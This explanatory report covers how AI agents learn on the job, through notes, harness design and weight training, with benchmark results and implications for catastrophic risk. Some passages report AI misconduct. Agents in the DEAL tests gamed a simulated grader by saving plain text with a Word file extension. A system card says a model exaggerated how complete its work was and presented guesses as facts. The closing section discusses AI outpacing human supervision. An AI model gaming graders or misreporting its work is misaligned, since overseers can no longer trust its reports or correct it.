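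Simply having more to choose from can also cause failures. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* keeps the model the same while adding tools, skills and helper agents to its harness. Leading agents began to fail tasks they had previously solved. The largest drop in performance on earlier tasks was 34.7%, after helper agents were added. An employer that keeps adding skill files should therefore retest the agent on its old work as well as the new.

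Newer tests measure transfer more directly. *AgentCL*, by Shu and colleagues, arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks so that researchers can control what agents can learn from earlier ones, and tests whether agents can combine lessons from several of them. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL alongside a similar test for machine-learning research, in which an agent plans experiments, runs them and picks the best result. That test measures whether earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it tries and how good its final result is.

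### Thirty games without improvement

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that agents did not improve at a game by playing it repeatedly, as they should if they could learn from experience through notes. In the game, Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI chose it because few people have written about it, so models are unlikely to know it from training, and because it consists almost entirely of text on cards. Epoch AI's test, EBR-bench, covers the opening part of the game, which takes a person two to four hours and has 21 objectives.

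Agents had the rulebook and could keep notes. They played 10 or 30 games, and only the last fifth counted, so they could experiment in the earlier ones. None of the models improved from game to game. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year before, but only because they played better from the start. Both were still far behind an experienced player, who completed 20 objectives.

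One reason was that the agents never mastered the basic tactics. A player's deck represents both health and time, and a day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to attacks and fatigue, so can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and played fewer than 8 rounds a day.

The models also explored very little. Before each game a player builds a deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Every model used just one of the 32 broad deck types in at least half of its practice games. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games as fast as it could to get to the ones that counted. An agent that tries only one approach can't learn from its notes that another would have been better.

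Epoch AI then gave the agents a guide by an experienced player, to test whether bad notes were the only problem. With the guide, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they had trouble applying good advice as well as writing it. A later, more specific guide helped more, so how much a note helps a model evidently depends on how explicit the instructions are.

### From under 1% to 79% on ARC-AGI-3

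On ARC-AGI-3, a test that also uses unfamiliar games, scores rose very quickly over the same year. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to find out what the squares represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who were also new to the game. To get 100%, it must complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as they did.

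The best model scored 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7%, and almost 100% with a custom adapter, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the higher figure, 99.9%. In November the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

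ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, so it tests sample efficiency, which Patel considers a central weakness of AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. So a model can learn from as little experience as a person does, at least in a small world that it can explore freely. It learns within the context, and nothing it learns has to last after the game.

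EBR-bench requires the agent to remember what it learns for much longer than ARC-AGI-3 does. A single game fills the context several times, so the agent keeps a lesson from an earlier game only if it survives repeated summaries or is written in the notes. Results are also harder to connect with their causes, because a bad choice of deck may only show in the score hours later, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the agent sees what an action does on the next screen.

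The harness can make a big difference to learning within a game. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program that predicts what every action will do, then checks those predictions against everything that has happened so far. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored 99% on the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% without it. This overstates the improvement somewhat, because when a first attempt went badly, the researchers had the stronger model try again and kept the better score. Still, the result suggests a remedy for agents that keep relying on outdated beliefs. The harness can catch an outdated program because it makes a wrong prediction, while an outdated written note gives no such sign.

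ByteDance Seed, the research group of the Chinese company behind TikTok, has tested learning within much longer jobs. Each of the 134 tasks in *EdgeBench* (2026) keeps an agent busy for at least 12 hours, with detailed feedback along the way. Human experts took an average of 57 hours per task. The group found that the speed at which agents improve during a task has doubled roughly every three months.

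### What changed on EBR-bench

The July result on EBR-bench is now out of date too. Epoch AI has since changed how it measures learning, and now compares an agent's best score at the end of ten games with its best score when it has only two games and both count. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. In July the difference had been zero or negative. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Opus 5.5 is not among them, so its gain may have depended on the setting.

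The human comparison comes from 13 people who played under nearly the same conditions as the agents, for up to 60 hours each. Epoch AI could not make them start again as beginners, so it measured their improvement by subtracting their score in the first two games from their score in the last two. The players knew the first games didn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would make their improvement look larger. If so, the gap between the models and human learners is even smaller than it appears.

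High scores can also come from a single discovery. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one card that let it bypass much of the game. Other models had used the card without discovering the exploit, and the best human player had used the same trick. Epoch AI has banned the card because it wants to measure broader learning. An employer, though, would welcome an agent finding a similar shortcut in accounting work, provided it was legal.

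Summarising the context more often also affected scores, helping some models and hurting others. Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower, or about 2.5 objectives, when the harness summarised at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's context limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher with the earlier summary. A firm that changes its model may therefore have to change how it manages the context, even if it keeps the same notes.

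The notes still had obvious faults when Generality Labs, an independent auditor, reviewed the test in July. Agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with stories about particular games instead of strategies. The auditor suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to know whether models will do this without being told, and it says that more capable models do take better notes. An employer has no reason to withhold that instruction, and can have the agent reorganise its notes every Friday and the accountant read the result.

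## Putting lessons into the model's weights

A rule in an agent's notes has no effect until the harness puts it back into the context. Training could remove that step by changing the model's weights. The model would then book consignment goods by delivery date without finding or reading a note, just as it already reads an invoice without instructions.

### Why change the weights at all

Patel's main reason is storage. By the figures he gives for Llama 3 70B on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the 54-token rule about consignment goods takes up 17 megabytes in the context, while its share of the weights would be about four bits. The context therefore holds enough detail for the model to act on one such rule, but it can't hold all the rules from a whole career.

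Dan Biderman makes the same comparison in *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on the podcast Training Data. He and Jessy Lin founded Engram, a start-up that trains models on what a team knows. He says the stored context for a single Wikipedia article takes up 80 gigabytes, not far below the size of a 70-billion-weight model. That looks exaggerated, since 80 gigabytes at Patel's rate would hold 250,000 tokens, far more than an ordinary article contains. But an agent can easily use 250,000 tokens in a long session.

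Contexts keep growing and newer designs store less per token, but Biderman says that in his experience the more compact designs always lose some accuracy.

A bigger context also doesn't help the agent know what to look up. If the invoice agent searches its notes for "Hartley Ceramics", it will miss a general rule about consignment goods unless it already suspects that these goods are on consignment. Biderman thinks a model has to learn where to look through training. Lin adds that an employee who hears about a colleague's project may remember related work that nobody asked about, and she thinks such associations can only happen in the weights. That goes too far, because a model can also connect two documents in its context, though something has to put them both there first.

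### What makes it hard

An office provides very few examples of each lesson, and training the model a thousand times on a manager's one sentence of feedback doesn't make up for the shortage. Training heavily on a small, narrow set of examples can also make the model behave worse on other tasks.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a small model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on other questions it could previously answer. When training could change all the weights, its score on those questions fell by 89%. When they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter of extra weights and leaves the original weights fixed, the score still fell by 71%.

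The training method also has to identify which action caused the result. To enter sixty invoices, the agent writes thousands of tokens as it searches, opens files and makes entries. If the accountant sends the work back without comment, the training signal is a single rejection of the whole task, though the only mistake may be one date.

Finally, putting one customer's lesson into the weights requires a private model, which is expensive to run, or at least an adapter that somebody has to train and test.

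### Training on the transcript

The most obvious method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce a given text, such as the transcript of a day's work. Patel calls this the wrong target, because nobody gets better at a job by memorising everything that happened each day. The transcript of the invoice session contains sixty suppliers' names, the contents of many files and the wrong date for the twelve crates. The lesson is one sentence in the middle, and the training gives it no more weight than the rest.

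Experiments confirm that training a model on a text teaches it little about that text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the passages. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before training.

Training on good answers instead of raw text helps, but it has drawbacks. The model learns from an expert's work, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Training on short answers can also make a model that normally reasons at length less accurate. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one such model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical answers without reasoning made its replies 29% shorter and reduced its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5%.

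### Reinforcement learning from verdicts

Reinforcement learning avoids the first of these drawbacks because the model trains on its own attempts. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets a score. Training then uses the difference between each score and the average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and Aᵢ is called the advantage. Suppose the agent enters a consignment invoice eight times and gets it right twice. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, including sensible steps such as opening the right file. Over many attempts these errors largely cancel out, because the correct attempts also open the right file.

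If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens with only one attempt, because its score is also the average. GRPO therefore can't train a model on ordinary office work, where the agent does each task once. Other methods compare an attempt with attempts at different tasks, but then a high score may only mean the task was easy.

### A model that teaches itself

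On-policy self-distillation uses the fact that a model can follow a correction in its context long before anyone has trained it on that correction. The same model plays two parts:

1. The student gets the task without the correction and attempts it.
2. The teacher gets the task with the correction. It doesn't write a new answer, but goes through the student's attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
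3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

After enough rounds, the model should behave without the correction as it used to behave with it. For each token, the advantage is

A = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gives "9 April" a probability of 60% and "28 March" 20%, while the teacher, which is given the manager's rule, gives them 5% and 90%. The advantages are about −2.5 and +1.5. The two models give the supplier's name similar probabilities, so its advantage is close to zero and training barely changes it. Comparing the probabilities largely identifies which action was at fault, and it doesn't require a score.

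In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then told it not to include n. The teacher gave lower probabilities to the few tokens that set the end of the range and barely changed the probabilities for the rest of the program.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. To measure forgetting, they also tested it on general knowledge, instruction following and writing. The table compares self-distillation with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers.

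| Training | Programming | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Self-distillation | 48.8% | 42.4% |

The model learned the most and forgot the least with self-distillation, though the differences in forgetting are small. It also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Self-distillation still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's judgements into a single number for each attempt, which is all GRPO uses, so part of the advantage came from more informative feedback.

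When the teacher's context also included the student's failed attempt, the teacher often repeated the mistake, and the student it trained scored 44.5% instead of 48.3% in a shorter run. Sinha and colleagues also found that models keeping a running total made more errors when their context contained errors.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the method to teach a model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which its earlier training could not have covered. They tested it with direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

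| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beat the other kinds of training, but it did not beat giving the model the article to read. This comparison assumes that search always finds the right article, but real search sometimes misses it. Still, a firm that only wants its agent to know some facts gains little from training if its search is good.

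In the more impressive result, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn: answering science questions, using software tools and answering medical questions. With self-distillation, the model improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, it got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing and four times as long, and the model still lost some earlier abilities.

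The method needs a model that is good at learning from its context. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with it than with supervised fine-tuning, but one with 7 billion did four points better and one with 14 billion did seven points better. This is encouraging for much larger models. But the examples came from experts, and a manager's offhand remarks would be harder to learn from. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversations with users to future work.

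### When the teacher knows too much

Self-distillation can also train away a model's habit of checking its work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on competition maths, using a teacher that had the full solution to each training problem. All five models got worse, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points, with the largest drop from 37.2% to 30.8%.

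The likely cause is that a teacher with the solution doesn't need to reconsider its steps. When the student writes "wait" and rethinks a step, this teacher rates that token as unlikely, whereas a teacher without the solution rates it as useful. Training with the solution therefore discourages it. After training, the models checked, backtracked and expressed doubt less often, even allowing for their shorter answers. They did as well as before or better when they could reason only briefly, but worse when they could reason at length.

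Kaur and colleagues also trained one of the models as a student of a larger teacher. The student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher was also given the solution. The harm therefore came from giving the teacher the solution, not from training on the student's own attempts.

Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite with Olmo-3-7B-Think, which rose from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions after self-distillation. However, Olmo was also the least affected of the five models in Kaur and colleagues' tests. A model may also improve on the subject it trains on while losing some of its ability to reason at length about others. The invoice agent would do its job worse if it learned the rule about consignment goods but stopped comparing its ledger with the stock count.

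The models' scores fell less when the teacher's context contained less information, such as only the final answer. A manager's one-line rule is more like a final answer than a full worked solution, so it may be safer to learn from.

Agents that take many steps are a harder case than models that answer one question. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of adding self-distillation to reinforcement learning for agents. The agents did household tasks and science experiments in text-based worlds, shopped on a simulated website and searched for answers to questions. The study used three model sizes and included GRPO for comparison, for a total of 132 training runs.

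No method beat GRPO consistently. GRPO averaged 49.7 across all the tests. Two of the ten other methods did better, averaging 54.3 and 51.3, and the other eight did worse. One method came first on the shopping site with every size of model, but it lowered the middle-sized model's score on the household tasks from 34% to under 2%. An employer who trained an agent this way would have to test it afterwards on all its work, including work unrelated to the training.

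Zhong and colleagues suspect that progress in this field looks faster than it is, because many papers copy scores for competing methods from earlier papers instead of running the methods again. Hübotter and colleagues ran and tuned GRPO themselves, so this criticism doesn't apply to their result. But the ten methods are related to theirs, and their tasks needed only a single answer, so their gains may not carry over to an agent that works through sixty invoices.

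### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues instead try to limit forgetting by changing as little of the model as possible. They replace one of 22 similar processing layers in the model with a memory layer, which is a table of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up a few dozen slots and uses their contents. The slots are weights, so training can change them, but each piece of text involves only a tiny part of the table.

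Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and changing those would damage everything. The method therefore gives each slot a score:

score = (slot's share of all lookups for the new text) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of samples of ordinary text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and n is how many of those samples used the slot. A slot that every sample uses scores zero no matter how often the new text uses it, because log(1001/1001) = 0. A slot that only nine samples use gets a multiplier of about 4.6. Training then changes only the top-scoring slots, which numbered 500 in the test with trivia facts.

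With Lin and colleagues' method, the model learned the facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on the other questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% and 71% for the others. They also tried many settings for each method, and theirs always gave the best combination of learning and remembering.

This is good evidence on forgetting, but the model was small (1.3 billion weights) and the test was about facts. The researchers also had to reword each fact many times to fill a batch of 64 examples. A company would need a model with a memory layer, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and again finds little forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged the model's mathematical reasoning.

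### Letting the model write its own lessons

If one sentence is too little to train on, the model can write more training text based on it. Zweiger and colleagues' system, SEAL, prompts a model to list the implications of a passage and then trains an adapter on the list. For the rule about consignment goods, the list might include "Crates that arrive in March belong in the March figures even if the invoice is dated April."

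SEAL also teaches the model to write better lists. The model writes several for each passage, and SEAL trains a separate copy of the model on each list and tests every copy with questions about the passage. It then trains the model to write more lists like the one that produced the best copy. Before this extra training, the model's own lists raised its score from 32.7% to 39.7%. Afterwards, they raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than lists by the much larger GPT-4.1.

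In a second experiment, SEAL let a very small model choose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for instance by rotating the examples to get more of them. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it learned to choose. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because the model could solve them with the right training settings.

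SEAL does little to prevent forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. SEAL is also slow, because training and testing a copy of the model takes 30 to 45 seconds for each list. Somebody also has to supply the test questions, which an accountant explaining a rule wouldn't usually do, although Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write them itself.

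Patel's more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is for a model to build a simulation of its job and practise in it. He cites EfficientZero, a system that learns Atari games. EfficientZero would probably beat a person at a new game if each had two hours with it, but it plays through dozens of imagined steps for every step in the real game.

A simulated accounts department is easier to build than a simulated election. The invoice agent could invent a hundred deliveries, some on consignment and some not, and practise choosing the date. But it would have to mark its own answers. If it had wrongly taken the manager's rule to apply to every delivery from that supplier, a night of practice would only reinforce the mistake.

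### One attempt and one piece of feedback

Tan and colleagues combine private practice with real feedback. Their test, DEAL, has one stream of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks, such as finding the spreadsheets on customer retention, analysing them and producing a workbook. The agent attempts each task once. A simulated user then scores the attempt and comments on it, using criteria the agent never sees.

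An agent soon stops improving if it learns from only one attempt at a task. If it books crates under the wrong date and gets a low score, it learns to do this less often, but the score doesn't show what to do instead. Even a good score doesn't show whether another approach would have worked better.

Tan and colleagues' method, self-rewarded exploration, avoids this problem without giving the user extra work. It saves a copy of the files before the agent starts. Once the user has responded, the agent makes seven more attempts in private copies. A frozen version of the original model uses the user's feedback and the first attempt to write a list of criteria, then scores the seven attempts against it. Training then compares the seven attempts with one another, as in GRPO.

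The private scores are unreliable, so Tan and colleagues worked out when the extra attempts are still worthwhile. Errors that affect all seven scores equally don't matter, because training only compares the attempts. If every remaining error is at most ε, choosing by private score helps whenever

(expected best of seven attempts) − (expected score of one attempt) > 2ε

On 100 of the research tasks, the seven attempts averaged 29.9 points out of 100, and the best attempt at each task averaged 60.1. The attempts with the highest private scores averaged 50.2. Selecting attempts by the model's imperfect marking therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement.

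The table shows results for Gemma4-E4B-IT, the smaller of the two models tested. The gain is the average improvement over an identical agent that doesn't learn, and the other columns give scores on 200 new tasks after the stream ends.

| Method | Research, gain | Research, new tasks | Office, gain | Office, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| Looking up past cases | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
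| Writing skill files | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| Training on the single attempt | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-rewarded exploration | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

Self-rewarded exploration did best throughout, and also with the stronger Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma kept its general abilities, averaging 52.9 on seven standard tests both before and after the office tasks. But on new office tasks, self-rewarded exploration beat looking up past cases by only 1.2 points.

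Written skills did badly partly because small models rarely open them. In a separate check, Qwen3.5-9B opened its skill files at most 0.5% of the time. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, opened skill files of its own 80% of the time and scored 87.5, compared with 81.1 without any. These results favour training for a firm that runs a small model on its own machines, but they don't show that training would beat written skills for the strongest models.

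Most of the improvement on research tasks came from practice, not the user's feedback. When Tan and colleagues left the feedback out and based the criteria on the task description alone, the score on new tasks still rose from 21.3 to 37.4. Including feedback added another 3.8 points. This helps explain why misleading comments did little harm in a shorter test, where the method still improved the agent when 80% of the comments were wrong.

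A house rule would be a stricter test of learning from feedback, because a model can't discover a rule through practice if it isn't in the task description. The method also learns slowly, and the manager would not want to explain consignment goods hundreds of times. Scores on new research tasks had barely moved after 100 pieces of feedback, and reached 28.1 after 200 and 34.6 after 500.

With the extra attempts, training on the 1,800 research tasks took 24 hours on eight high-end chips, or about six minutes of one chip's time per task. That was only a third longer than training on single attempts, because the practice runs while other work goes on. But the agent can only practise work that it can do in a copy of the files. It can't practise asking a supplier about a missing delivery note, for example, because that would mean telephoning the same supplier seven more times.

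Training on a user's scores can also teach an agent to cheat. In early runs, agents saved plain text with a Word file extension and still got partial credit, because the simulated user judged only the words. Tan and colleagues now give invalid files a score of zero. A busy manager who approves reports without opening the attachments would create the same incentive.

### Learning behind a chat service

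*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system that reuses each real attempt instead of making new ones. The system sits behind an ordinary chat connection, so a firm can attach it to an existing agent by changing one line of code. It stores each conversation with its result, trains an adapter on random selections from the store, and deploys the updated adapter while the agent keeps working. It discards each conversation after a set number of updates, because training becomes unstable when the model has changed too much since it produced the conversation.

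Fallah and colleagues tested self-distillation on 100 conversations in which Qwen3-8B had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The other model changed its tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B followed the rules 27.2% of the time before training and 75.2% of the time after self-distillation. The rate was 49.0% with the next best training method and 24.1% when the model was given earlier conversations in its context instead of being trained. The self-distilled model also forgot roughly half as much of what it had learned from earlier conversations as the version that relied on its context.

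A hundred conversations is much closer to what one office can supply than the amount most training methods require. The comparison with putting earlier conversations in the context is less impressive, because including them made this small model slightly worse than having none. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, with an automatic check on whether the model followed the rules.

Self-distillation did best in CLaaS but poorly in DEAL, where it scored 26.1 on new research tasks, compared with 41.2 for self-rewarded exploration. One possible reason is that the teacher in DEAL had feedback on the first attempt but had to judge seven other attempts. For example, "You used the wrong date" doesn't help much in judging an attempt that used the right date and the wrong account. DEAL's tasks are also longer, and Zhong and colleagues found self-distillation unreliable on tasks with many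 steps.

### What companies use

The clearest commercial success is Cursor Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, which learns by predicting which suggestions programmers will accept. It avoids most of the obstacles because examples are plentiful, each suggestion is short enough to leave little doubt about why a programmer accepted or rejected it, and every customer uses the same model.

The same design would not work for house rules, which differ between firms. In June 2026, Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users in this way.

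Engram is trying to sell this. It trains a separate model for each team, usually as an adapter, on the team's documents and its conversations with agents. Its partners are Microsoft, the document-sharing software company Notion, and Harvey, which makes AI for law firms. Lin, who led the research on sparse memory, says companies often want conflicting things from a model, so she expects everyone to end up with their own. She and Biderman think the leading AI companies are too focused on building one very capable general model to make this a priority.

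Engram's immediate selling point is lower cost. Biderman says a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000, because it doesn't have to search and reread files. Those are his best examples, and providers already charge much less for text they have recently processed, which Lin agrees solves part of the problem.

Engram needs access to a model's weights, so it works most easily with openly available models. A customer who wants the strongest closed model would need its owner's cooperation. Biderman also says nobody has worked out which knowledge belongs in the weights and which in notes. He would write down a hotel room number but memorise the password to his home. By that standard, the rule about consignment goods probably belongs in the weights if the firm has used it for twenty years, and in a note if the accountant is thinking of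 changing it in January.

Lin said a breakthrough would be an intern that people can teach over time and that actually gets better. She said "everybody's waiting to see that".

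## What learning on the job would change for catastrophic risk

An AI company with an intern like the one Lin describes could have it work on the company's next model. AI research is mostly computer work, so an AI remote worker could do it, and doing it well would make later AI systems more capable. Researchers who study catastrophic risk watch for this because AI could then improve faster than people can supervise it. By catastrophic risk they mean the worst harms AI might cause, such as human extinction or the collapse of international order. Learning on the job would also make safety tests less informative, because developers test a model before release, and a model that keeps learning may behave differently a month later.

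### The remote researcher in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, with capability thresholds that call for stronger precautions. One former threshold, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. The company would also have to explain in writing what a model with harmful goals could do and how it had reduced that risk.

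The threshold's wording did not specify how much the model had to learn. Employers hire junior researchers partly for what they will be able to do in a year, so fully automating the job should include that improvement. But the company could also have read the threshold as a list of a junior researcher's tasks, and a model might do all of those tasks without remembering any of them.

By February 2026, the threshold had become hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that it was getting harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now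 separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the remote researcher. A model now crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling progress would take more than twice as much work by its researchers. If a normal year makes AI nine times better by some measure, a year at double speed would make it 81 times better (9 × 9).

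Replacing the entire research staff is much harder than replacing one junior employee, so a model could do the work of every new hire and still be unable to replace the whole staff. Anthropic says that its current threshold has been difficult to define in practice, and that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

### What the models still lack as researchers

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, bases this conclusion mainly on staff's daily use of the model. Staff found that the model often presented guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them. It also exaggerated how complete its work was,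 failed to verify important claims, ignored key instructions and sometimes kept trying things that weren't working.

Forgetting is not one of these main weaknesses, but it may contribute to some of them. A junior researcher, for example, would probably stop exaggerating after a supervisor had complained twice. But another Anthropic result suggests that memory is only part of the problem. In the company's CoBench test, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. The model therefore has much of the written knowledge of a long-serving employee. Mythos 5.1 still scored below 85%, the minimum Anthropic would expect from a true substitute for its staff.

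METR also tested Mythos 5.1 and found it strongest at tasks with plentiful, objective feedback, such as a competition to train a small language model quickly. It was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that feedback in real AI research is rarer and more expensive than in most tests, so the work depends more on foresight and on finding ways to check one's own ideas, which researchers often call judgement or taste. A researcher who gets one useful result a week has to learn a lot from it, so the model's weakness here overlaps with the low sample efficiency that worries Patel. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks.

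Mythos 5.2 followed in November. METR (2026) considers it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research.

The other condition in the policy, a doubling of the pace, is more contentious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found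 most informative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, since METR had published its estimate only days earlier. Anthropic could defend the decision on the grounds that METR measured progress mainly on well-defined tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. Still, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 doesn't rule out a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

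Staff surveys don't settle the matter either. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that it less than doubled overall progress. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

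### Copies that pool their lessons

Copies of a model could combine everything they learn on the job, so that in effect one AI would be learning every job in the economy, while a human bookkeeper can pass on only some of what she learns to a few colleagues. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel argued that such a system might quickly become a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, with no further improvement in its algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" because it would come from AI doing ordinary jobs instead of designing better AI.

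Ten thousand copies would collect about 40 years of work experience every working day. But they wouldn't learn 40 years' worth of lessons, because most would be doing similar work and learning the same things. Many firms would also refuse to share what their agents had learned, and some of it would be wrong at other firms, like the rule about consignment goods. Extra copies also don't speed up lessons that take time. A firm that wants to know whether a price rise will lose it customers over the next year has to wait the year, however many agents it uses.

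Pooling what copies of a model learn can bring every copy up to the level of the best one, much as the assistant in the call-centre study, which was trained on many workers' chats, mainly helped beginners. To go much further, the copies would have to discover things that none of them knew, as a research team does.

Greenblatt's comparison of a training run with a human lifetime shows why sample efficiency matters so much here. If a model learned as much from each experience as the best human learners, but needed m times as much computing as a brain to do it, a single run would pay for this many lifetimes of learning:

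10²⁷ / (m × 3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 / m

Nobody knows what m would be. If it is 1, Greenblatt presumed that even a run of 10²⁶ operations, or about 330 lifetimes, would be enough for a vastly superhuman AI. But he warned that efficient learning might take a great deal of computing, in which case the rapid rise to superintelligence that Patel described might not happen. If m is 1,000, the larger run covers only about three lifetimes.

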